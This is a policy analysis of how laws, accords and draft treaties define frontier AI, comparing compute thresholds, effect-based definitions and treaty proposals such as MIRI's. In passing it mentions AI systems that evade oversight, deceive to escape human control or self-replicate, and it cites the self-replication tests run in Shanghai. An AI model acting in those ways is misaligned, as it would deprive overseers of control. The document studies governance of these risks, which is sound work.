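*Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026) reports that technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September, separately from Trump's order. The accord, which newspapers discussed at the beginning of November, is not an agreement between states. *The AI accord leaves weapons out* (Mahmood, 2026) describes its contents as internal safety controls, an oversight team, external audits and continuous monitoring of models during training and deployment. Its aim is to prevent cyber, biological and chemical threats.

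The order uses "super intelligence" broadly enough to include spam filters, which the accord's signatories presumably did not mean to audit. The accord's list of threats is therefore a better guide to its coverage than its title. Mahmood mainly objects that the list omits autonomous weapons, armed drones and AI agents that could start sophisticated cyberattacks on their own. Mahmood also notes that nothing in the accord legally compels the companies to act.

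Talks between the United States and China also have a broad subject. AI was expected to be a key topic when President Xi Jinping visited Washington in late September. On 11 November, Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported US Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's announcement that the two countries had begun a dialogue on artificial intelligence. The term "artificial intelligence" is precise enough for a dialogue, which does not require either government to act on a particular model.

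A US–China agreement that imposed real duties would need much more careful wording. Mahmood cites estimates that American laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and reports that some policymakers in Washington want to extend the lead to as much as two years before negotiating. A strict reading of the Seoul definition could cover only American models if the lead is six months. A definition that included every model within a year of the best would cover both countries' models now, but might exclude Chinese models if the lead grew to two years. Each government could therefore support whichever wording mainly restricted the other, and describe its choice as technical.

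The G20 is unlikely to produce more exact wording. The United States holds the presidency and will host the leaders' summit in Miami in December. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that a White House official said Washington would press members not to establish new AI oversight bodies. That leaves limited room for the G20 compact on AI that Britain has sought. Members could still agree on general wording, but without an oversight body each would interpret it for itself.

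In *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, Wagman (2026), a Harvard fellow and former head of Israel's anti-money-laundering authority, proposes wording that the two main rivals might accept by limiting their agreement to catastrophes that neither wants. It would cover systems capable of "autonomous replication", of speeding up the development of their successors, of evading oversight, or of enabling catastrophic biological or cyber harm. Because waiting until such a system exists would be too late, specified work would slow or pause when agreed warning signs appeared.

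The list of catastrophes is well chosen, because it avoids subjects on which agreement is unlikely, such as surveillance and censorship. The warning signs are less settled, because they use adjectives instead of numbers. They include "rapid growth" in how much AI research AI does by itself, "sharp movement" towards dangerous capabilities and "unusual increases" in compute. Suppose AI led 10% of a company's research in January and 20% in July. One government could call that rapid growth and demand a pause, while the other could call it the normal trend. The proposal could work if the parties attached figures to these phrases beforehand, but they would then have to negotiate numerical thresholds.

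### Definitions based on effects

Some researchers would define the danger by the effects an AI system can have, whatever its size. In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue that American policy wrongly treats the national security risk of AI as growing with training compute. Their counterexamples include small models that Ukraine's military runs on cheap hardware, with roughly a thousandth as many parameters as the smallest language models, and a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to find the radars and missile equipment on American and allied destroyers. No threshold for frontier models would come close to covering these small models or the dataset.

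Their alternative defines "AI weaponization" as the "intentional employment or objective immediate capability" of an AI system to do any of the following:

- cause physical, digital or psychological harm
- create a decisive asymmetric advantage in conflict
- materially facilitate such effects.

Gupta and Reddie's definition joins intention and capability with "or", so either is enough. A terrorist who uses an ordinary model in an attack has weaponised it, because the use is intentional. A system that can design new pathogens also counts, even if its developers meant only to do medical research. The definition therefore doesn't require proof of what a developer intended, but it also lacks the kind of exemption for peaceful purposes that the Chemical Weapons Convention contains.

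The definition also requires the harm to be immediate or achievable with "trivial modification". A model that monitors crops from the air could be adapted to find tanks, but it falls outside the definition if that would take substantial retraining.

Several of these terms would be hard to use in a treaty. "Psychological harm" includes disinformation at a scale designed to disrupt critical civic processes, and the United States and China would probably disagree about whether a dissident's campaign counts. A "decisive" advantage in conflict may be impossible to judge before a war. The definition also covers military AI, which the UN resolutions excluded. States have only just agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and still have no treaty on them, so they would be unlikely to accept a frontier AI agreement that covers these weapons.

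Gupta and Reddie also think that a clear definition would make policy more stable. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a framework restricting exports of chips and trained models, and within four months announced that it would rescind the framework. In December 2025 the Trump administration allowed sales of advanced Nvidia chips to approved Chinese customers. Gupta and Reddie attribute these reversals partly to the lack of a settled account of the harm that the controls were meant to prevent. With such an account, officials might have had to explain why the danger had gone away. But the reversals followed a change of administration and concerned trade and diplomacy as much as security, so better wording alone would probably not have prevented them.

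Companies have also had trouble with descriptions based on effects. Bello recounts that Anthropic had promised stronger precautions for a model that could "significantly help" certain groups to create and deploy chemical or biological weapons. In April 2026 the company acknowledged that, "under a very literal reading", a new model already met this description, but said the model did not reach the level of risk it had in mind. It rewrote the threshold in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but its own wording hadn't expressed what it meant. The company could change that wording without asking anyone, whereas a treaty party in the same position would have to persuade its rivals that it had meant something else.

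### Two descriptions and one small biology model

A hypothetical model predicts how changes to a virus's surface affect its ability to escape the immune system. It has 7 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 2 trillion tokens of genetic and protein data. Vaccine makers use it to prepare for new variants, but someone malicious could use the same predictions to look for a variant that existing vaccines would not stop. The model can't hold a conversation or write a program.

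Its training compute is easy to work out:

6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

That is less than a hundredth of the European Union's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. The 2023 US executive order had a separate, lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequences, but the model would fall just below that too. Lowering the European Union's threshold enough to include the model would also cover many harmless ones. For example, training a basic chatbot with 3 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens takes slightly more compute, 9 × 10²² FLOP.

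The Seoul definition excludes it because it is not general-purpose. The Bletchley description and Gupta and Reddie's could include it, but reasonable readers might disagree on several points.

| Description | Wording in dispute | Reason to include the model | Reason to exclude it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | Narrow AI that "could exhibit capabilities that cause harm" | Its predictions could help someone to design a dangerous virus | It only produces predictions, and a person would have to cause the harm |
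| Bletchley | "Match or exceed" the most advanced models | It may be better than any of them at this task | It can do almost nothing else that they can |
| Gupta and Reddie | "Materially facilitate" harm | It could save months of laboratory work | Making and testing a virus would still take expertise |
| Gupta and Reddie | "Trivial modification" | A short program could make it search for dangerous variants | Only an expert could tell which results were useful |

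Both texts are probably better read as including the model. There is no other obvious reason for the Bletchley Declaration to mention harmful narrow AI, and Gupta and Reddie give pathogen design as an example of a weaponised capability. But the vaccine makers' government would have a reasonable argument against inclusion, particularly under a definition that called their product weaponised.

Even testers in the same country can disagree. Bello notes that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found in 2024 that models from Meta and Alibaba had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". The Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and concluded that none had. The two groups may have used different tests and interpreted the phrase differently. A treaty that contained only the phrase would not settle which group was right.

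The parties could reduce the uncertainty about the biology model by agreeing on examples in advance. An annex might include a model that can rank changes to a human virus by how well they evade immunity, and exclude one that only predicts protein shapes. Inspectors could apply these examples without measuring compute or proving anyone's intentions. The annex would not cover kinds of model that nobody had thought to list, so the parties would still need the general description and someone with the authority to interpret it.

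## Frontier AI definitions in national and regional law

A law can't leave a doubtful case like the small biology model unsettled as easily as a declaration can, because companies that face fines need to know whether the law applies to them. Since 2023, most governments that have regulated frontier AI have used a training compute threshold, usually 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP, to decide which models their laws cover. These laws differ more in the legal consequences of crossing the threshold than in the threshold itself.

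### The 2023 executive order

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 regulated "dual-use foundation models" and defined them in two ways, as *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains. The first definition, in words, covered models with at least tens of billions of parameters, trained on broad data and useful in many contexts, that performed well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. These tasks included helping non-experts make biological weapons and evading human control through deception. A model met this definition even if its developer had added safeguards to stop people from using the dangerous abilities.

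The second definition was a placeholder until the Department of Commerce wrote detailed technical conditions. It covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data was mainly biological sequences. Only this definition determined which developers had to report to the government. A general-purpose model therefore counted if and only if its training used more than 10²⁶ operations.

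The department proposed a reporting rule in September 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. The threshold of 10²⁶ "integer or floating-point operations" outlasted the order because California, New York and the sponsors of a bill in Congress all adopted it.

### What the number does in each law

The European Union's AI Act regulates "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", and the law presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP has them. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that the model will reach it. The developer may argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk.

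The Commission can also designate a model below 10²⁵ FLOP, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. It considers seven criteria, including the number of parameters, the quality and size of the training data, benchmark results and the number of users. A small distilled model could qualify this way if it was very capable and widely used. A model above the threshold is presumed to qualify, but its developer can rebut the presumption.

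California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archived copy of the law, defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A foundation model must be trained on broad data, "designed for generality of output" and adaptable to many different tasks. The threshold alone determines which foundation models count as frontier models, so officials can't add a dangerous model below it and developers can't remove a harmless one above it. The legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies or behind the frontier might pose a catastrophic risk in future, and said that this might require another law.

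New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (New York State Senate) takes effect on 1 January 2027. It now defines a frontier model in almost the same words as California's law. Illinois has also enacted a law on frontier AI, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, leaves the compute threshold to a presidential decree. The decree covers a system only if it meets the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, uses the most advanced AI technology of its time, and poses risks that could seriously and widely affect people's lives, physical safety or basic rights.

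Even if all these governments adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, their laws would cover different models. A model trained with 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP could be covered only by the European law, because only the Commission can designate models below the threshold. California would automatically cover a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, while the European Union would let the developer argue for an exception and South Korea would cover the model only if it met the other two conditions.

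| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | What it classifies | Training compute in FLOP | Effect of the number | Test of company size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US executive order | Revoked in January 2025 | Models | More than 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | Necessary and sufficient for reporting | None |
| EU AI Act | In force | Models | More than 10²⁵ | Sufficient unless rebutted, not necessary | None |
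| California SB 53 | In force | Models and their developers | More than 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient for foundation models | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Models and their developers | More than 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient for foundation models | More duties above $500 million in annual revenue |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | In force | Systems | At least 10²⁶ | Necessary, not sufficient | None for the safety duties |
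| China's generative AI measures | In force | Services offered to the public | None | None | None |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Proposal | Models and their developers | More than 10²⁶ | Necessary and sufficient for foundation models | Two tiers, by revenue and AI spending |

South Korea's choice of "system" as the unit could matter for products that combine models. A system might send easy questions to one model and hard ones to another. If each model took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the system's cumulative total is arguably 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, though neither model would be a frontier model in California.

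### Tests of the company

California and New York place some duties on every frontier developer, such as publishing a basic report on each new model and reporting serious incidents. Only a "large frontier developer" must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. A developer is large if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates stops a big company from avoiding this requirement by training its models in a small subsidiary.

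New York's original law, signed in December 2025, covered models that had taken more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of computing to train, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's comparison. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs roughly $140 million now but would cost about $83 million in two years if chips keep getting cheaper at the estimated rate. The original law would then have stopped covering a model of that size, although the model would be no less dangerous.

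Revenue has a different weakness, because a company can spend heavily on training long before it earns much. The US House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a July bill, addresses this by also counting spending. It calls a frontier developer large if, over the previous 36 months, it had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. For a very large developer, the thresholds are more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. Only a very large developer would need a licensed independent organisation to assess how well it manages its risks.

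Suppose a start-up earns $100 million a year, has spent $2 billion on AI over three years and trains a model with 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The July bill would treat it as a large developer. Under California law it would be a frontier developer but not a large one, so it would not have to publish a risk framework.

Company size is a poor way for a treaty to decide which models are dangerous, because a developer's low revenue doesn't limit the harm a thief or terrorist could do with its model. It also works badly for government laboratories, which may have no revenue. It can still help decide which companies should bear the cost of audits and reports.

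### Which training counts

New York and the July bill follow California in counting fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the threshold. Cooley points out that a model could therefore cross the threshold through later training.

The AI Act also counts cumulative training compute. A recital in its explanatory preamble lists generating synthetic data among the activities that count toward the total. The American texts do not mention synthetic data, so the same model can have a higher total under the AI Act than under California law.

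Responsibility is harder to assign when one company further trains another's model. Suppose a start-up downloads a model that took 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and fine-tunes it with another 10²² FLOP. The result appears to be a frontier model under California law, because the count includes the original run. But the law defines a frontier developer as someone who "has used, or intends to use" enough compute to meet the threshold, and the start-up has used only 10²² FLOP. On this reading the start-up has no duties, while the original developer may not know the new version exists. Under New York law, companies that only host other developers' models or build applications on them are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

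The European Commission's 2025 guidelines address this more directly. A company that modifies someone else's model takes on a provider's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. In this example, the start-up would take on those duties if it used more than 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The rule is easy to apply, but it misses changes that use little compute and make a model much more dangerous, such as training it to stop refusing harmful requests.

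New York's original law also covered models made by distilling a frontier model. An earlier State Senate bill text limited this to smaller models with "similar or equivalent capabilities". The distillation provision would have covered some very capable models trained with far less than 10²⁶ FLOP, but the amended law dropped both it and the cost test.

Treaty drafters should avoid an oddity in the July bill, which counts compute for any "substantial modification" of a model but defines that term as a significant change in how a developer deploys the model, such as releasing its parameters or adding a feature. Such changes may need no training. The term seems to serve two purposes, determining how much compute to count and when a developer must reassess the risks.

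### Exemptions for research and defence

The AI Act excludes systems intended exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, and models developed solely for scientific research. Its definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models in research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. South Korea excludes AI that serves only national defence or security.

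California's definition has no general military exemption, so a model remains a frontier model when the Pentagon uses it. But the law excludes the "lawful activity of the federal government" from the catastrophic risks that developers must manage, so they need not count lawful military uses among those risks. New York has the same exclusion and applies its law only to non-governmental bodies. It also exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and Empire AI, a research consortium, while California has no comparable academic exemptions.

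These exemptions make sense in domestic law, because a government has other ways to control its own laboratories, but they would be much more damaging in a treaty. If the United States and China copied the European wording, either could train a model with 10²⁷ FLOP in a defence laboratory outside the treaty. Each would probably worry more about the other's military models than about its commercial ones.

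The laws also differ on models that a company uses internally but does not release. The main duties in European law apply to models that companies place on the European market. California requires large frontier developers to send the state regular summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. An agreement meant to slow AI research done by AI would need to cover these models even if companies never sold them.

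### China's rules on services

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, apply to services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, and set no compute threshold. A provider must undergo a security assessment and file information about its algorithms if its service has "public opinion attributes or social mobilisation capacity", meaning that it could influence what people think or help them to organise. The measures don't cover a company or research institute that develops a model but doesn't offer it to the public in mainland China.

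The technical requirements for the assessment do include numbers. Under a 2024 document, a model should refuse at least 95% of the test questions that it ought not to answer. A company can pass this test by training the model to refuse, so the result shows little about the model's capabilities.

China's regulators already know a great deal about public chatbots, but these measures give them no reason to ask about the size of a training run for a model that a company does not release. A treaty on frontier AI would therefore require China to do more than change a numerical threshold.

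Britain has no statutory category either. Its AI Security Institute tests models by agreement with their developers, as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes, so the developers can decide which models to submit.

### Proposals in the US Congress

No bill before Congress had become law by early December 2026, so the United States has no federal statute defining frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals. Each would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

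The FRONTIER Act began as a bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office puts the July version's threshold at more than 10²⁶ operations. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The revised version contains no binding federal safety standards and is the least prescriptive of the three.

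Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also allow an agency of the Commerce Department to set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or on what developers put into making frontier models. Most of the draft's measures would take effect after 18 months.

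Both bills depend more on their definitions than the state laws do, because they would restrict what companies may do, not just require them to report it. Officials also couldn't enforce a maximum rate of capability growth under the SAFE AI Act without agreeing on how to measure capability.

### One model under each law

A hypothetical company had $2 billion in revenue last year. It trains a general-purpose chatbot with 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, including reinforcement learning, and sells it around the world. It has never trained a larger model.

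| Law or bill | Does it cover the model as frontier AI? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, unless the company rebuts the presumption | The model is five times the threshold |
| California SB 53 | No | The model is half the threshold, and high revenue doesn't make up for this |
| New York RAISE Act | No | The test is the same as California's |
| South Korea AI Basic Act | No | The model is below the decree's number |
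| China's generative AI measures | No, but they cover the chatbot as a public service | Compute is irrelevant |
| US executive order, revoked | Not for reporting | The placeholder required more than 10²⁶ |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | No | The model is below the threshold |

In Europe, the company must test the model, reduce any systemic risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. In California it has no duties under SB 53. Under the MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts, the company could need a licence to release the model if Congress set the threshold at 10²⁵, but not if Congress set it at 10²⁶.

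The result changes if the company adds 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning, which raises the total to 1.1 × 10²⁶. California then covers the model and treats the company as a large frontier developer. South Korea covers it only if the system also meets the decree's other two conditions. If the company had instead distilled the original model from someone else's frontier model, New York's first law could have covered it, but the amended law does not.

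If the company also owned a second model above 10²⁶ FLOP, it would be a large frontier developer under California law, but its risk framework would have to cover only the second model. The law would encourage the company to report serious incidents involving the first model but would not require it.

The example is realistic, given Anthropic's disclosure about its Claude models. A law can apply to a company but fail to cover one of its models, even when that model is among the most capable in the world.

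### Whether different definitions obstruct an agreement

Bommasani and colleagues call harmonisation critical to reducing the burden on developers, who would otherwise have to satisfy several sets of rules. This is a good reason for governments to align their laws, but it doesn't show that they must do so before signing a treaty.

In one respect, compute thresholds are unusually easy to reconcile. Every model above California's threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP is also above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, so a company can obey the EU's law without breaking California's. Reporting deadlines are similarly compatible. New York allows 72 hours to report a serious incident and California allows 15 days, so a company that always reports within 72 hours meets both deadlines.

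A treaty can also define a term only for its own purposes. The five naval powers did this in 1922 when they agreed to measure a ship's size by "standard displacement". States that accepted the description of autonomous weapons in September 2026 did not have to rewrite their military doctrines first, although the description imposed no duties on them.

But states would still need domestic laws to carry out the treaty. Suppose it requires each government to report every model above 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a compromise between the two main thresholds. The European Union's threshold is lower, so it already learns about such models when companies plan to sell them in Europe. The American state laws start at 10²⁶ FLOP, so they would give officials no legal right to ask about the hypothetical company's model. China's measures do not require developers to report training compute.

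A government can implement the treaty with its existing law if that law covers the same developers and uses and its threshold is no higher than the treaty's. This gives negotiators a reason to choose the highest threshold in use, so that fewer governments have to ask their legislatures for new powers. That threshold is 10²⁶, which already excludes some frontier models, so choosing it could make the treaty easier to conclude but less useful.

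New York shows that this risk is real. Its governor signed the original law on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and three months later the state adopted much of California's wording. According to Cooley, it also dropped compulsory annual audits and a ban on releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The two states harmonised quickly, mostly because New York moved its stricter law closer to California's, though it kept some stricter provisions, including the shorter reporting deadline.

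#### Accepting another government's rules

Mutual recognition would let governments keep different laws and accept compliance with one as compliance with another. California and New York already allow this for incident reports. Their officials may designate federal rules that are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" the state's own, and developers can then follow those rules instead. New York also requires copies of the reports.

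Two countries could make a similar arrangement to save companies from doing the same work twice, but mutual recognition works only where both regulate the same model. The EU would have no Californian safety framework to recognise for the hypothetical company, because California did not require the company to write one.

Companies may reduce the gap between jurisdictions themselves by following the strictest rule everywhere. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls Europe's ability to influence foreign companies in this way the Brussels effect. The effect is plausible for risk testing, since a developer that has tested a model for Europe doesn't need to test it again for California. But a company can keep a product out of Europe instead, as Meta did with some of its Llama models in 2024, citing unpredictable regulation. A treaty that restricted training would also need governments to verify what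 companies did, no matter how many chose to meet the European standard.

#### Interests built around a number

The best reason to worry about divergence is that each threshold gives some companies an interest in keeping it. In the United States, the state laws don't currently cover developers whose models fall between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. Many of these developers would have to hire staff and publish assessments if a treaty used the lower threshold, so they have reason to lobby against it. Not every company defends the threshold that suits it, however, since Anthropic has proposed 10²⁵.

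European institutions have also been slow to change their threshold. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites researchers who recommended raising it to 10²⁶, which would have matched California's. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended many parts of the AI Act in July but left the 10²⁵ presumption unchanged. This is only weak evidence of entrenched interests, because the Commission can change the number through a separate procedure and keeping it low now looks wise.

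A national legislature can settle such disputes by overriding local laws, but no legislature can do this between countries. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a draft federal bill from 2026 that would have restricted state AI laws for three years. None of the three current proposals would override stronger state laws, so even Congress may leave several definitions in force.

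Differences between legal thresholds seem a smaller obstacle to a frontier AI treaty than the lack of a legal category. The European Union's and California's thresholds differ by a factor of ten, but both count training compute in similar ways, and both jurisdictions already require companies to track it. The United States and China, the two countries that matter most to a treaty, have no comparable category in national legislation. This might make bargaining easier, since neither has a statutory threshold to defend. But an American president who promised to report large training runs would need either a new law from Congress or another executive order like Biden's, which a successor could revoke on their first day in office.

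## Definitions in draft treaties to limit AI

Researchers and campaigners have drafted treaties to limit AI, some with articles, thresholds and inspection rules. No state has negotiated any of them. Their drafters all want limits on AI, so the drafts are poor evidence of what governments would accept. They are more useful for seeing which definitions people choose once they have decided to restrict something and must write the clause.

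### A complete draft

The most detailed text is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, published in November 2025 by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). MIRI regards AI much smarter than people as a threat to human survival. The agreement would halt progress towards such AI, potentially for decades, under a coalition led by the United States and China.

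Article II defines artificial superintelligence as AI so capable that it "could plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". Inspectors could hardly test a model for that, so the draft uses the definition to state its aim and bases its main ban on numerical limits on training. The parties presume that developers who exceed those limits without authorisation were trying to create superintelligence. A government therefore couldn't defend an illegal training run by saying that it only wanted to build a less capable system.

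| Training compute in FLOP | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No oversight |
| Above 10²², up to 10²⁴ | The state must report the code, data and expected compute beforehand, and American and Chinese inspectors must both approve the run |
| Above 10²⁴ | Banned |
| Above 10²³ in a post-training run | Banned |

Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement counts as post-training. People could keep using these models, even those trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. The drafters counted between 50 and 100 such models in mid-2025 and noted that developers had published the parameters of many, so nobody could stop people from running them. But a company further training an old model that had taken 10²⁵ FLOP could use at most 10²³ FLOP per run, or 1% of the original compute.

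The draft also specifies how to count operations on numbers of different precision. Inspectors would use the actual number of operations or the equivalent in 16-bit operations, whichever is higher. For example, if a run performs 1.5 × 10²⁴ operations on 8-bit numbers, converting them to 16-bit operations might halve the total and bring it below the banned level. The run would still be illegal because inspectors would use the actual count.

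The treaty's technical body could authorise exceptions for activities such as safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The United States and China could each veto an exception.

### Why the limit is below today's frontier

The drafters say they would prefer to limit what a trained model can do. They chose to limit compute instead because "no one has the technical ability to confidently predict" a new model's abilities before training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* gives another reason: tests for dangerous abilities miss dangers that nobody has thought of.

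Nobody knows how much compute superintelligence would take. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that companies' usual forecasts, which relate training compute to how well a model predicts text, can't provide the answer, partly because they assume that algorithms and data stay the same. MIRI compares the situation to driving through fog towards a cliff at an unknown distance, and concludes that the driver should brake.

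A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP is about a third of the 3 × 10²⁴ used to train DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that was close to the state of the art in August 2025. A training run at the limit would cost around a million dollars. MIRI did not think the frontier models of the time were dangerous in the relevant sense, but it wanted a margin for algorithmic progress because it imagined the agreement taking effect one or two years later. That margin could disappear before the agreement took effect. If training efficiency improved sixfold a year, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP after two years would match one of 3.6 × 10²⁵ at the time of drafting, twelve times DeepSeek-V3's total.

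MIRI did not set a lower limit because it wanted to preserve more of AI's benefits and keep ordinary users from breaking the rules by accident. It describes the 10²⁴ figure as a gamble that existing methods and data could not produce superintelligence with that much compute.

### A thousandfold disagreement

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for international agreements on AI. Four of them focus on verification and set no threshold. The other four, which include Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023, revised 2025) and *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, set thresholds that differ enormously.

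| Proposal | Ban above (FLOP) | Ban above (FLOP/s) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP) | Licensing or monitoring above (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft | 10²⁴ | None | 10²² | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100 chips) |
| *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* | 10²⁵ | None | None | None |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10²⁷ | 10¹⁹ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁷ |
| *Keep the Future Human* | 10²⁷ | 10²⁰ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁸ |

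The second row needs a correction. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, which Koopmanschap also co-wrote, mentions 10²⁵ only as an example of an "initial ceiling" that would trigger closer scrutiny, which is weaker than a ban.

Nobody can reliably measure the danger, so the gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ reflects different judgements about whether it is worse to set the limit too high or too low. MIRI wants to stop AI development near its 2025 level and treats a limit that is too high as potentially fatal. A ban above 10²⁷ would let a company use ten times as much compute as Anthropic did for most of its 2026 models, which makes sense only if models somewhat beyond the present frontier are tolerable under licence.

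The proposals would also place different demands on governments and companies. At $2 an hour for an H100, a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP costs roughly $1.4 million and one of 10²⁷ roughly $1.4 billion. The lower limit would restrict universities and small companies in every country, while the higher one would affect only a few very rich developers. *Keep the Future Human* gives an example in which the US government starts by asking companies to stop any new run that might exceed 10²⁷ FLOP and to register those above 10²⁵. A president could probably persuade companies to give up a future project more easily than their next ordinary product.

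Some drafters have changed their own thresholds. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, list the thresholds in earlier proposals. The lowest is 10²¹ FLOP, from Miotti and Wasil (2023), in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*. Miotti then co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, which requires licensing from 10²⁵ FLOP and sets the ban at 10²⁷, a million times higher than his earlier threshold. Tolga Bilge, who also co-wrote *A Narrow Path*, had previously proposed a ban above 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Technology had not advanced nearly enough in the meantime to explain a change of that size, so the threshold seems to depend heavily on the rest of the plan.

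### Why some drafts also limit speed

Training compute doesn't count the compute used to run a model, so *Keep the Future Human* adds a limit of 10²⁰ FLOP/s on inference, roughly the peak speed of 100,000 H100s. This would restrict even a model trained with well below 10²⁷ FLOP if somebody ran it on a large enough cluster.

A speed limit can also slow illegal training, giving other states more time to notice it. A cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP/s, the figure in *A Narrow Path*, would need 10⁸ seconds, or more than three years, to reach 10²⁷ FLOP.

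MIRI's draft applies the same idea to chips outside inspected facilities. Owners would have to keep any cluster faster than 16 H100s in a declared and monitored building. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few private individuals would be affected. Running continuously, 16 H100s would take a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. To stop owners from passing off a large cluster as several small ones, the draft counts chips together if they are in the same place, have a fast enough connection or work jointly on a task.

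The difficulty is finding a cluster that its owner hasn't declared. Koopmanschap and Barten studied how small a data centre must be for outsiders to miss it. The table combines their findings with MIRI's assumption that the chips use 8-bit numbers and run at half their maximum speed.

| Undeclared H100s | What outsiders could see | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
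| 100 | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 320 years |
| 1,000 | Cooling equipment like that of a hotel or hospital | 12 days | 32 years |
| 10,000 | Large cooling plant, usually visible to satellites | 28 hours | 3.2 years |

These descriptions assume that nobody is hiding the building. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, the largest of which could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in about four months. They trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner and think about a million might remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

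The stricter limit is therefore much easier to break in secret. MIRI acknowledges that inspectors probably couldn't reliably find clusters as small as 16 H100s, and says it gave little weight to ease of monitoring when choosing its thresholds. A government might prefer 10²⁴ as the safer limit if it trusts its rivals to obey, but it has reason to prefer a limit it can check if it expects them to cheat.

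### Drafts that use other triggers

Scholefield and colleagues propose a Conditional AI Safety Treaty covering general-purpose AI above a compute threshold. Crossing the threshold leads to audits of the model and of the developer's security and management, not to a ban. A network of national AI safety institutes could then pause development if it found the risks unacceptable. Existential Risk Observatory's announcement, *new ai safety treaty paper out*, includes loss of control of AI among these risks.

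This design lets the parties sign before they agree on how much compute is dangerous. It also makes "unacceptable" the most important word in the treaty and leaves the institutes to apply it. Scholefield and colleagues concede that nobody yet knows how to design evaluations that are valid, reliable and comprehensive. The UK's institute has said that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe.

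Researchers also disagree about the burden of proof. Scholefield and colleagues contrast Luca Righetti's proposal for tests convincing enough to persuade governments that a model is dangerous with Miotti and Wasil's view that developers should have to show that their model is safe. If the tests are inconclusive, development continues under Righetti's approach and stops under Miotti and Wasil's. A treaty that said only "unacceptable" would leave the American and Chinese institutes to argue about the burden of proof when they were already assessing a particular company's model.

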